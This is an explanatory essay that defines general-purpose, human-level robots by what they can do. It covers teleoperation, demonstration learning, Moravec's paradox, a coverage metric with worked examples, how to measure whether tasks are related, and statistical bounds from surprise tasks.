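# Defining a general-purpose, human-level robot by what it can do

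## Robots, tasks and autonomy: the background

A general-purpose robot is meant to do many kinds of physical work, whereas most robots now in use do only one. Engineers have expected this to change for decades. In December 2009 Eric Berger of Willow Garage, a Silicon Valley robotics start-up, remarked in Scientific American's *The Do-Anything Robot* that the all-purpose robot had been "five or 10 years from happening for about 50 years". Companies now announce humanoid robots for ordinary homes, and both makers and critics compare these robots with people. Whether the comparison is fair depends a good deal on who or what is controlling the robot.

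*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a glossary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the usual technical definition of a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". "Actuated" means moved by motors or similar devices, and "manipulation" means handling objects. The control system counts as part of the robot. Under this definition, a vacuum cleaner is a robot if it steers itself round a living room, but not if its owner pushes it. Autonomy is the ability to carry out a task using the machine's own sensing, without a person stepping in. A task is a goal in a physical setting with a stated condition for success. For example, the task of turning a sock inside out succeeds when the whole sock is reversed.

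Teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance, shows how loose the phrase "a degree of autonomy" is. In October 2024 Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event, and Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) concludes that hidden operators were almost certainly steering them. The robots had the hardware to tend bar but not the software. The home robot Neo attempts laundry in a similar way, with a person in a virtual-reality headset working its arms, according to Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026). A teleoperated robot shows what its body can do under competent control, but the skill is the operator's. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), by Fung, Bachrach and colleagues at Meta, says that neither remotely commanded robots nor robots that follow pre-programmed instructions have the autonomy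 of a true AI agent.

### One weld, or whatever the household asks

The industry for robots that follow programmed instructions is large and successful. China's factories use about 2 million industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). In the United States, carmakers remain the biggest buyers.

A basic robot arm on a car production line might make one weld on each car body. The line brings every body to the same spot, and a clamp holds it there. The arm moves through a stored series of positions, makes the weld at a stored point, and goes back to wait for the next car. It can do this for years, largely because engineers arranged the plant so that every car arrives in the same place. The arm does not check where the car is, so if a body sat ten centimetres to the left, the arm would still go to the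 stored point and miss the place it was meant to weld.

A household robot asked to clear the table and load the dishwasher has to find the dishwasher, keep track of the plates after they leave the camera's view, and carry on when a chair has moved since yesterday. Alper Canberk of Sunday Robotics, a company that builds home robots, gives roughly this example in WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, and adds that many robots do well in rooms they have seen before but struggle in a new layout. The household may also want the same robot to fold shirts an hour later.

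This is why a robot's success at welding is weak evidence that it could handle household chores. A million good welds show only that it can deal with one situation, while a household presents many, most of which nobody listed in advance. The same is true when the single task is hard. Popular Science describes a robot from the French start-up Gobano that folds towels in an industrial laundry. Towels stretch, wrinkle and flop in ways that a car door does not, so the robot has to assess each one separately, and it puts difficult towels back on the heap to try again later. Gobano claims a 99.5% success rate over an 18-hour shift, at 68% of a human worker's throughput. Even if these figures are accurate, they cover only white towels on one table. LG's home robot CLOiD is broader but less proficient. At a trade show in January 2026 it attempted several chores, and it took 30 seconds to fold a towel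 that a person had already laid out for it. It could pick up a milk carton but could not reach into a hamper for the towel.

The reverse inference also fails. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* points out that building a robot that does a task once is much easier than building one that does it hundreds of times a day for years. The welding arm has that endurance, but a short video of a home robot doesn't show that the robot has it.

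### How robots are now taught

Programmers used to write out a robot's movements by hand. That works for a weld, where the movements never vary, but it works badly for handling a sock, where the movements have to vary. One reason, according to *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) by the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence, is that people cannot put into words what they know how to do with their hands. Detailed instructions for playing the violin barely get a student started, and a robot is worse off because it does not yet know how to hold anything.

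So engineers mostly use learning from demonstration. As the roboticist Benjie Holson describes it in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, somebody teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times, engineers train a model on the recordings, and then the robot can do the task. The recordings pair the robot's camera images at each moment with the movement the operator made. Training adjusts a neural network until, given the images, it outputs something close to the operator's movement. The network then drives the motors without the operator.

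The resulting program, called a policy, turns sensor readings into movements many times a second. It can be written as a function *a* = π(*o*), where *o* is the current observation and *a* is the next action. A policy for the sock task takes in camera images of a sock between two grippers and outputs the next small motion of each gripper.

Most developers now start such a network from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Physical Intelligence's π0.6, for instance, builds on networks already trained on text and pictures, and adds many recordings from real robots. In Holson's example, a model trained this way has already learned something about what a teapot is and that people fill it with water, so the demonstrations only have to teach it how to handle one. The last step is fine-tuning, which is further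 training on data for one task or setting. For the sock, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its model on about eight hours of data, which Understanding AI puts at 176 successful examples.

The sock was part of a larger trial that shows roughly what the method can do. In September 2025 Holson published a list of 15 everyday tasks for robots, such as using a key and washing a greasy pan, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them within about three months, using under nine hours of data for most tasks. Scientific American counts 11 completed tasks and Understanding AI counts 10. The counts probably differ because of an orange that the robot peeled with a tool the rules did not allow. The company leaves that task out of its own tally.

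On average the policies succeeded 52% of the time. For comparison, the company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier training on robot data. That model completed none of the tasks and on average got 9% of the way through them, against 72% for the main model. So the eight hours of sock data were useful only on top of a great deal of earlier training on robot data. The company reported these results itself, and Understanding AI adds that the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. Still, a published failure rate is more informative than a demonstration video, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts, as Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*.

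The robot often learns only a narrow skill this way. Holson says of the same results that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to need about ten times more data. Understanding AI's reporter watched a robot from the company Galbot move boxes from a shelf to a chute in a pharmaceutical warehouse in China. Galbot had to retrain it for every new product, though the company said this took only five minutes.

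Developers are trying several ways to overcome the shortage of data. AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where people steer robots through tasks in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. Others let the robot practise in simulation, where thousands of attempts need only computer time. Gobano combines the two, starting from human demonstrations and refining the folds in a simulated laundry. A robot trained in simulation performs a practised routine well until an unexpected kerb or child gets in the way, a weakness that Jim Fan, who directs robotics at the chip maker Nvidia, calls the "blind gymnast" problem, according to Hindustan Times. In August 2026 the start-up Generalist announced a model that it says can complete a new task after a single human demonstration. Skild AI soon made a similar claim for tasks of up to ten minutes. If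 independent tests confirm these claims, the figure of "hundreds of demonstrations" will soon be out of date.

### Moravec's paradox

Computers have beaten chess champions since the 1990s, yet a robot needs eight hours of coaching to reverse a sock. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy can be hard for machines, and vice versa. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving. Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks made similar observations in the same decade.

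Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that it feels effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he argued that it feels hard because humans are bad at it, a limitation machines don't share.

Many people in robotics repeat the paradox as established fact. In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that nobody had ever tested it. A test would involve rating a sample of tasks by how hard each is for humans and for machines, then plotting the ratings. Researchers never discuss the countless tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, because they are dull, and they mostly ignore tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices.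 That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and anyone who looks only at those will see an inverse relation. Narayanan also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and people stopped citing it. He takes that as a warning to anyone reassured by the belief that robotics will stay hard.

A year earlier, Ege Erdil had defended a version of the paradox in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). He concedes that a skill's age alone cannot explain the paradox, since basic communication is an old skill and computers far exceed us in bandwidth. He adds a second condition, that the skill must have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, so that selection kept acting on it. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. He therefore expects software engineering and much of mathematical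 research to be automated before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. He admits that the evidence is weaker than he would like. Physical Intelligence offers a third reading, that the paradox is mainly due to missing data, because the web is full of text but nobody writes down how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan.

Some readers of AI as Normal Technology replied that Narayanan had attacked a claim nobody made. They said the paradox contrasts neat abstractions with messy physical reality, and was never a law about all tasks. In their example, 32 bytes can hold the state of a chessboard, but no practical amount of data fully describes a flower. This seems to me the most defensible form of the idea, though it loses most of the predictive power that Erdil wants from it.

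Recent measurements support Narayanan's worry about sampling, though only for tasks on a screen. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 100 puzzles of five types to people and to three AI models. They measured difficulty by response time for the people and by the length of the written reasoning for the models. Within a puzzle type, the puzzles that were harder for people tended to be harder for the models too, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Pooling all five types made the correlation negative, between −0.51 and −0.32, largely because arithmetic was the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models. Whether these data support the paradox therefore depends on which puzzles are counted together. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long tasks for AI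 systems that operate a computer, tasks that should take a person longer tend to be harder for the AI systems too. Of the tasks that should take a person over two hours, 76.3% were hard for the AI systems, but so were 44.4% of those that should take under half an hour.

Neither study involved a robot, and the paradox remains unproven as a general law. The physical evidence is also mixed. In the summer of 2026 a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has, even though running is a very old skill. Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler for a robot than most work because "the floor doesn't do anything." Socks and towels, by contrast, move and change shape when handled. It seems safe to say that people's sense of effort is a poor guide to what a robot can do, and that one impressive feat, however hard it would be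 for a person, is not evidence that the robot can do other tasks.

To have general, human-level physical ability, a single robot would have to do many unrelated physical tasks, in places built for people, about as well as a person does them. Playing baseball and then packing a suitcase, with the same body and the same software, would be a start. The judgment would not depend on how the robot worked inside.

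## The definition stated exactly

The definition sets five conditions. One fixed system must do many tasks, the tasks must be unrelated, and the system must do them in human environments and at least as well as a reference human. The reference human is the person or group whose performance sets the standard, such as an untrained adult. A human environment is a place that people built for their own use and have not altered for the robot. The definition is functional, meaning that it does not specify the mechanism.

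Other definitions differ mainly in how much they demand. McKinsey's *A leap in automation* describes general-purpose robots as completing "diverse, unrelated tasks across different settings", but sets no standard for how well they must do those tasks. Geordie Rose, a co-founder of the robot company Sanctuary AI, asks for much more in the company's *The Case for General-Purpose Robots Over Special-Purpose Robots*. His robot could do any work a person might reasonably be expected to do, from nursing to aerospace engineering. Much of an aerospace engineer's work happens at a desk, so a robot could fail Rose's test for reasons that have little to do with its physical ability. The five-part definition counts only physical tasks.

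### What each condition keeps out

Each of the five conditions excludes a kind of machine that could meet the other four. Hardly any real robot fully meets four of them, so some of the examples here only come close to doing so, and two are imaginary.

A fleet containing the best existing robot for every task would fail the condition of one fixed system. A delivery robot can't inspect a pipeline, and the fleet's range would grow whenever anybody built another single-purpose machine. Looking at the best robot for each task is still a sensible way to find out what robotics can do. Epoch AI, a research institute, does roughly this in its survey of robotics, which reviews the evidence on industrial, household and navigation tasks one by one. It reports that autonomous robots already deliver food in several cities, carry goods through warehouses and inspect infrastructure in remote places, all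 with high reliability.

A robot can reach human level at one task without doing the "many tasks" the definition requires. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, had its F.03 model sort packages for ten hours alongside one of its interns. AI CERTs reports that the robot sorted 12,732 packages and the intern 12,924. One contest on one sorting line is weak evidence, but if the figures are right, the robot did 98.5% as much work as the person. Sorting is still its only demonstrated task, so the requirement that the tasks be unrelated doesn't apply.

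Fox News describes a robot arm that researchers trained on 1,000 everyday tasks using less than 24 hours of human demonstrations. The method, called Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer, retrieves what the robot learned from earlier tasks and reuses it for new ones. This makes training efficient, but it also suggests that the tasks are related, because two tasks are unrelated when training on one helps little with the other. Relatedness is a matter of degree and takes more care to judge than this, but a robot that had learned a thousand ways of picking things up and putting them down would clearly be less general than one that had learned a thousand unrelated tasks.

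The condition about human environments excludes, for example, an industrial arm that welds brackets, ices cakes and sews pockets as well as a person, but only because engineers have built a fixture for each job that holds every bracket, cake or pocket in exactly the same position. Sanctuary AI calls such places structured environments, and Rose considers them a "get out of jail free" card for special-purpose machines. In an ordinary bakery, where the cakes stand wherever the baker left them, the arm would miss them.

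The human standard excludes most robots that attract attention today. Researchers at Stanford and Caltech recently put a humanoid robot in a laboratory kitchen it had never seen. Their system, HomeBody, explored the room, collected bags of coffee and threw out spoiled milk and juice cartons. In a second task, it searched its stored images for someone's tablets, found the right drawer and handed them over. However, Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that the robot stands still between movements while a remote AI model runs, that its finger motors overheat, and that parts of the video are shown at 14 times real speed. The robot has also done only two tasks so far, and the definition requires many.

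### Coverage, and why an average misleads

A robot may meet the human standard on some tasks and miss it on others, so the definition needs a number as well as a yes or no. Coverage is the share of a stated range of tasks on which the robot reaches the human standard. Each item in the range is a pair, consisting of a task and a place, for example loading the dishwasher in one particular flat. If there are *n* pairs, let *r*ᵢ be the robot's success rate on pair *i*, and let *h*ᵢ be the reference human's. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if *r*ᵢ is at least *h*ᵢ, and 0 if it is lower. Then coverage is

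*C* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

where the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. With equal weights, *C* is simply the fraction of pairs on which the robot does at least as well as the person. Pairing tasks with places matters because a robot that can load the dishwasher in one flat out of ten should get a tenth of the credit for dishwashers.

The average success rate, which most people would choose first, can hide much of what a buyer needs to know. Suppose the human standard is a success rate of 0.9 on each of ten equally weighted tasks.

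| | Success on tasks 1 to 6 | Success on tasks 7 to 10 | Average | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Robot B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0% |

A household can leave six jobs to robot A without supervision. Robot B fails four attempts in ten, so somebody has to stand by for every job, and it would complete three jobs in a row only about 22% of the time.

Real scores show the same problem. On 25 November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a benchmark in which language models write code to steer a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a mean score of 71 out of 100, with partial credit for unfinished work. It completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It got full marks for warehouse navigation and excelled at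 the toy piano, the abacus and the conveyor belt, so these four tasks presumably account for 40 of the 61 completions. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all nine together put five dishes in the rack in 90 trials. If a person would succeed nine times in ten at every task, Astra's other 21 successes could bring at most two more tasks up to that level. Its coverage would therefore be between 40% and 60%, and only in simulation.

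A robot gets no extra credit for exceeding the human standard. Rose points out that a special-purpose machine will always beat a general one at the job it was built for, but this does not count against the general robot, because the definition compares it with a person.

Coverage has weaknesses too. A robot that scored 0.89 on all ten tasks would have a coverage of 0%, although nobody living with it would notice the difference from a person, so testers should publish each task's success rate next to the total. Small samples are a bigger problem. If testers allow ten attempts per task and pass any robot that succeeds at least nine times, robot B will pass a given task by luck about 5% of the time and has a 38% chance of passing at least one of the ten. Under the same rule, a robot exactly as reliable as the person would fail about a quarter of its tasks.

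The choice of weights also needs to be justified. If robot A's four failures are the jobs that fill 70% of a household's working hours, weighting by hours cuts its coverage from 60% to 30%. Coverage also depends on what counts as success. When Artificial Analysis added a breakable dish in a separate experiment and told the models it was fragile, seven of the nine broke it at least once. A success condition based only on where the dish ends up would miss the breakage.

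### Baseball, then a suitcase

Two tasks are too few to show that a robot is general-purpose, but playing baseball and packing a suitcase are a useful pair because they differ in almost every way.

| | Playing baseball | Packing a suitcase |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Follow a small, fast ball and several running people | Recognise clothes in a heap and estimate what will fit |
| Speed | React within a fraction of a second | Take a few minutes, since little moves by itself |
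| Force | Swing a bat hard and absorb the impact of a catch | Press a jumper flat without cracking the glasses beneath it |
| Rules | Follow a long written code that every player knows | Respect an airline's limits on weight and liquids |
| Judgement | Decide which base to throw to and when to run | Decide what the trip calls for and what to leave behind |
| Dealing with people | Cooperate with teammates, see through opponents, avoid collisions | Find out what the owner wants, including what they forgot to mention |

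At 100 km/h, which is slow for a professional pitch, the ball travels the 18.4 metres to the batter in about two thirds of a second. Engineers solved a small part of this problem long ago. In 2011 the German Aerospace Center's robot Rollin' Justin could catch balls with its bare hands, even two at once. According to WYSO, an American public radio station, the robot's cameras tracked the ball, and a separate computer with 32 processor cores calculated where the hand should go and sent back instructions within 80 milliseconds. Justin missed about two balls in ten. Any throw harder than an underarm toss could break its fingers, and it could not pitch, run far or pick up a ball from the ground.

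A more general system can struggle even with a slow ball. In 2026 Anthropic compared its Claude models with people at controlling robot dogs. With some practice, people steering by hand could nudge a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass. This requires quickly noticing that the ball has gone off course and correcting for it, which Claude struggled to do. Justin was far better with a ball because its makers had built its system specifically to catch one.

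Packing a suitcase needs less speed, but robots are not obviously closer to doing it. In 2026 the British start-up Humanoid released a video of its robots putting a bottle of olive oil and a packet of cocoa into a paper bag. LeBigData's *Vidéo : ce robot galère à mettre une bouteille dans un sac* defends their slowness on the grounds that they were working without a hidden operator. That is fair, but one successful bag doesn't give a success rate. Generalist's *Research Preview* includes a robot that folds a cardboard box and packs an item into it, and closing the box requires millimetre precision. The closest measured success rates are for a much simpler task. Berliner Zeitung cites a test in which GPT-6 Astra, working two robot arms, put a red block in a bowl in 19 attempts out of 20, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 managed 8. On a trickier task Astra succeeded twice in 20. Packing a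 suitcase involves dozens of objects, most of them soft, and the last few have to fit around the others.

Packing also depends on feeling how hard one is pressing. Benjie Holson says in Scientific American that Physical Intelligence and Sunday Robotics work around the need for touch with a camera on the robot's wrist. The robot infers the force from how far the camera shows the rubber fingers and the object bending. Holson says this works far better than he expected.

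Doing both tasks is harder than doing each separately. The hand has to survive a hard catch and then pull a zip, and a design that suits one may be bad for the other. Holson notes that a robot on two legs needs sudden, powerful movements to stop itself falling, and he considers that energy unsafe around people. A bedroom leaves much less space for such movements than a baseball field. The robot also arrives at the suitcase with dirt on its hands, and one of Holson's challenges is for a robot to clean peanut butter off its own gripper. If engineers fine-tune the robot's policy on folding shirts after teaching it to bat, its batting may deteriorate, since further training changes the same network. The robot has to switch from baseball to packing when someone asks it to, without an engineer's help.

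### What may change before it stops being the same robot

The system under test is everything that people must leave unchanged while testers score the robot: its body, software, learned weights, controls and permitted outside help. A workable rule is to freeze all of this before anyone announces the tasks. After that, the robot may change itself in any way using the equipment it came with, but if a person modifies it, it becomes a different system.

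A robot may swap its hands for others, as a baseball player puts on and takes off a glove, provided that it makes the swap itself and the time taken counts. If a technician makes the swap, the range of tasks the robot can do depends on the workshop that supports it. Spare hands are also expensive. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from a robotics conference in November 2026, puts the price of Sharpa's best hands at $50,000 each. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson guesses that one of his challenges will take at least splash-resistant hands "or a whole bunch of spares". This definition would allow the spares if the robot could fit them itself.

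Learned weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, and replacing them can quickly turn one machine into another. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its latest model for Holson's tasks, so the results show how quickly the company can prepare a robot for a new job, not what one unaltered robot can do across all the jobs. A robot that stored a separate set of weights for every task and chose the right one after hearing an ordinary request would count as one system, because nobody would have altered it and the definition ignores the mechanism. Using surprise tasks largely answers the objection some people will have, that such a robot is a collection of specialists and not really general, because it would have no specialist for most of those tasks.

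A fixed system is still allowed to learn. People improve with practice, so forbidding a robot to do the same would put it at an unfair disadvantage. In the Artificial Analysis benchmark, each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for later. Such practice counts toward the preparation budget, which covers all the demonstrations, practice and engineering that testers allow before they score a task. This budget should be the same for every robot in a comparison.

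Remote models are becoming common. HomeBody sends its questions to GPT-6 Astra in a data centre, while a gaming laptop calculates the arm movements. Justin's computing also happened off the robot in 2011, but now somebody else may own the model that controls the robot. On 13 October 2026, Generalist and Physical Intelligence both opened waiting lists for access to their best robot models over the internet. As Understanding Robots explains in *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*, a customer's robot would send photos and other sensor data and get back a list of actions, much as a chatbot developer sends text and gets text back.

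There is no good reason to exclude a remote model from the system, but if the connection drops halfway through packing, the robot has failed. It is difficult to ensure that the model stays fixed, because customers of such services cannot see the exact weights. A provider could replace the model between the baseball and suitcase tasks without the tester knowing. A fair test therefore needs a promise from the provider that the version will not change. The tester also needs to establish that the robot is connected to a model and not a hidden human operator.

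Companies may also sell several machines as one product. In Humanoid's kitchen video, the humanoid robot mostly takes spoken instructions and passes them to robots on wheels, which do the packing. A firm could likewise sell a batting machine and a packing machine under one name, with one app. The definition allows any mechanism, but it requires one body, or at least a set of parts that travels together and tackles every task as a unit. The best reason for this requirement is that an owner can extend a fleet's coverage by buying another machine, without any machine in it becoming more general. A manufacturer could still bolt a batting arm and a packing arm to the same base. That would satisfy "one fixed system" and might even pass a test with two tasks, but nobody can bolt on an arm for each of several hundred. Holson's contest explicitly excludes industrial orange peelers, but a test with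 enough tasks doesn't need that rule, since an orange peeler would fail the other tasks.

The same model in two different bodies counts as two systems. Generalist reports that its model works on a seven-jointed arm and a six-jointed arm from different makers, and that a test of sorting fasteners used no training data from the six-jointed arm. This is good evidence that the model is general, but a buyer can't infer from it what either arm can do in a kitchen, because reach, strength and grip also limit coverage.

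A small experiment by Robocurve shows how much a robot's controls, which are easy to overlook, can matter. Robocurve is a two-person company, founded in 2026, that tests robots independently. According to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, its software can connect more than 260 language models to robots. In the experiment, OpenAI's Astra had to make robotic arms stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, the arms repeatedly had to wait for Astra's next response before they could move on. Robocurve then added tools, developed with OpenAI's coding system Codex, that let Astra adjust the speed of movement and send several commands at once. The model and the number of times the robot could call it stayed the same.

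Laurente-Ticong gives the results. With the original controls the arms succeeded in 5 attempts out of 10, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average computing cost of $164.34 per attempt. With the new controls they succeeded in 10 out of 10, took 4 minutes and cost $12.72. Ten attempts on each side is not many, but if the controls made no difference, a gap this wide would appear only about 3% of the time. If the human standard for the bottles were a success rate of 0.9, the same model would fall short with one set of controls and reach it with the other. (A person needs a few seconds, so under a strict time limit both versions would fail.)

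Anthropic similarly found that its own models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had trained beforehand, or used simple tools for orientation. Anthropic concludes that the models' capability depends heavily on how they are connected to the robot. A claim that an AI model "can do" a physical task is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the robot's body and controls. If the controls are changed between the baseball and suitcase tasks, the robot counts as a different one, just as it would if its arms were changed.

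### Football, a tango and an unfamiliar building

In 2023 two people argued online about whether robots lagged far behind chatbots. The sceptic observed that a single chatbot could write dialogue, code, job applications and news articles at a level comparable to people, and asked to see a robot with the same range. The robot should play in a football match and a basketball match, and dance a tango in a crowded room, responding to its partner's pressure and steering round the other couples. It should also walk into a building it had never seen and clean it, which meant identifying the stains and the chemical bottles, and scrubbing hard enough to remove the dirt without damaging the surface. The sceptic would accept eighty per cent rather than perfection, and nine-year-olds as the other players, so long as nobody got badly hurt.

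The other person replied that machines were already superhuman at such tasks, but not at all of them combined, because nobody had tried at the necessary scale. A motor can keep a ball balanced on a rail, and a small drone can stay in the air after losing part of a wing. Both tasks require reactions faster than any human's. In this person's view, most of the sceptic's list was a routine job for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error towards a numerical goal. The obstacle was hardware, since only a few hundred suitable robots existed and they cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. There was also no commercial reason to build a two-legged robot janitor, and even less reason to build one that dances.

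The sceptic was right to require that the same robot meet the standard for each task everywhere, including in a building nobody prepared. That requirement is what makes the definition hard to satisfy, since the standard for each task is only a child's. The reply concedes this point. If machines excel at the tasks but not at "the full set combined", they lack general ability under the five-part definition, whatever the reason. The examples are also weaker than they look. Balancing a ball on a rail only requires keeping one quantity steady, so a motor that does it perfectly is no evidence that a robot could lead a partner across a dance floor.

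The reply was right that speed and precision are not the main obstacle, and its argument about scale was reasonable. Robotics has since gained some of that scale. In 2024 Unitree released the G1, a humanoid cheap enough for researchers and start-ups to buy and modify, and Understanding Robots credits it with a boom in new methods. Maniformer, a company founded in February 2026, has already collected more than a million hours of real-world data, partly by paying people about $12 per usable hour to do housework with its grippers. ChinaTalk, which reports those figures, still thought after the November conference that robots able to act without task-specific programming were a long way off. This doesn't refute the argument about scale, because nobody knows how many hours of data would be enough.

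The commercial point is also sound, up to a limit. Few buyers want a robot janitor that can dance, so they could reasonably give dancing a small weight in a measure of coverage. But if they also give no weight to unfamiliar buildings, soft objects and moving people, a special-purpose machine will score high.

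## Which tasks count as unrelated, and how many are needed

Two tasks are related to the extent that training on one reduces the training needed for the other. Most people would say that folding towels and folding shirts are much the same task, because a robot that learns the first has learned much of what it needs for the second. Roboticists speak of transfer when a robot succeeds on objects, places or tasks that were absent from its training. If transfer from towels to shirts were complete, a robot trained only on towels could fold shirts immediately, whereas if it were partial, the robot would need some practice on shirts, but less than a beginner.

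The saving can be written as a number. Let *N*(B) be the hours of demonstrations that a robot needs to reach the human standard on task B, and let *N*(B|A) be the hours it needs once it has learned task A. The relatedness of A to B is then

*R*(A→B) = 1 − *N*(B|A) / *N*(B)

If a robot takes ten hours to learn to fold shirts from scratch, but four hours after learning to fold towels, *R* is 0.6. A value of 0 means that learning A first saved no time on B, 1 means that B needed no further learning, and a negative value means that learning A made B slower to learn. *R* can change when the order is reversed. Learning shirts first probably helps more with towels than the reverse, since a towel has no sleeves or collar. Two tasks count as unrelated if *R* is small in both directions. Any cut-off, such as 0.1, is arbitrary, so testers should choose it in advance and publish it.

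### Looks, skills and training

People more often judge relatedness by whether two tasks look alike or by listing the skills each requires. The last column of this table contains estimates, because filling it in properly would require a training experiment.

| Pair | Do they look alike? | Do they share skills? | Would training carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels and folding shirts | Yes | Nearly all: finding an edge, flattening, folding | Probably a great deal |
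| Knitting and sewing | Yes: needles, thread, fabric | Some: fine finger control, keeping thread taut | Probably a little |
| Playing baseball and packing a suitcase | No | Few: seeing objects and reaching for them | Very little, if the robot can already see and reach |

Knitting and sewing are hard to classify as related or unrelated. A knitter pulls loops of yarn through other loops with blunt needles. Someone sewing pushes a sharp needle through existing cloth and has to keep two pieces lined up. Whether these are the same skill depends on how finely one divides skills. They are related if the list of skills includes "managing thread", but not if it has "forming loops" and "piercing cloth" instead.

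Appearance and skills can also both mislead about whether two tasks are related. Physical Intelligence announced π0.7, a vision-language-action model, in April 2026. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which robots had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the training data showed only the opposite trip. Both trips involve the same food and the same two doors, yet the company's earlier models struggled with the new one. A model trained on only one action in a scene tends to repeat it and ignore the instruction. π0.7 could make the new trip, but it relied on a second model that generated images of how the scene should look after each step.

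A robot's body also limits which tasks it can do, however much it practices. Physical Intelligence's robot learned to turn a sock inside out, but the company did not attempt the same with a dress shirt because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

Relatedness depends on the learner as well as on the tasks. For a robot that learned exceptionally well, training on any task would help with every other. If testers measured relatedness on that robot, all its tasks would count as related, and it would fail the definition because it was too general. Testers can avoid this by measuring relatedness on a reference learner, such as a published model with a fixed training recipe, and using the same one for every robot.

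Measuring every ordered pair among a hundred tasks would take 9,900 training runs, so testers would have to measure a sample and judge the rest by shared skills. Measuring pairs would also miss combined effects, since a hundred tasks that each help very little with a new one may still help a lot together. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of its robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a randomly chosen fifth. The first did significantly worse on short tasks that were absent from training, although both had the same amount of data.

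### Could a machine that knits and drives do everything?

In an online argument about how narrow existing AI was, one participant suggested that if knitting and driving together require every human ability, a machine that learned both, rather than having the knowledge built in, could do everything a person can.

The supposition is false for physical tasks. People knit and drive sitting down, so neither activity requires running, swimming or carrying a wardrobe upstairs. The supposition also conflicts with the participant's own estimates, which were about four separate skills for controlling vehicles (road vehicles, aeroplanes, helicopters and spacecraft), two or three for athletics, and one for knitting, crochet and sewing together. By that count, a machine that could knit and drive would have two of the seven or eight skills.

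Another participant in the same discussion assumed that an activity can differ from driving in ten yes-or-no ways, which gives at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024, activities that use the same general skills. With ten such families of skill, the figure rises to 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. The participant admitted that the assumptions were bad. Still, two good-faith estimates of the number of human skills differed by about 29 orders of magnitude, which is a good reason not to base a test on a list of skills.

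A machine with all the component skills might still be unable to combine them. Ai and colleagues say that earlier robot models could not recombine skills to do new tasks, and often had trouble with the instructions they had been trained on.

A third participant pointed out that driving involves much more than moving a wheel and pedals. The driver also reads signs, remembers a speed limit posted minutes earlier, plans a route and avoids jolting the passengers. A person who has learned both to drive and to knit can clearly learn many other things. But if engineers trained a machine on a large, separate set of examples for each task, its success would show only that their method worked for those two tasks. A more informative experiment would be to give the machine a third, unrelated task and measure how much training it needed.

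### Fifty-nine surprise tasks

Suppose that testers have agreed on a range of tasks and stopped modifying the robot. The robot's coverage, *C*, is the unknown share of the range on which it reaches the human standard. If the testers draw *n* tasks at random, the robot has a chance *C* of passing each one, so its chance of passing all of them is *C*ⁿ. A robot that can do half the range will pass two tasks a quarter of the time, but ten only about once in a thousand tests.

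If a robot passes all *n* tasks, the testers can calculate a 95% lower bound on its coverage, *C*. This bound is the coverage at which the robot would pass all *n* tasks just 5% of the time. Solving *C*ⁿ = 0.05 gives *C* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Tasks drawn and passed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on coverage | 5% | 22% | 55% | 74% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

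A robot with coverage below the bound would have passed the test less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the tested robot's coverage is above the bound.

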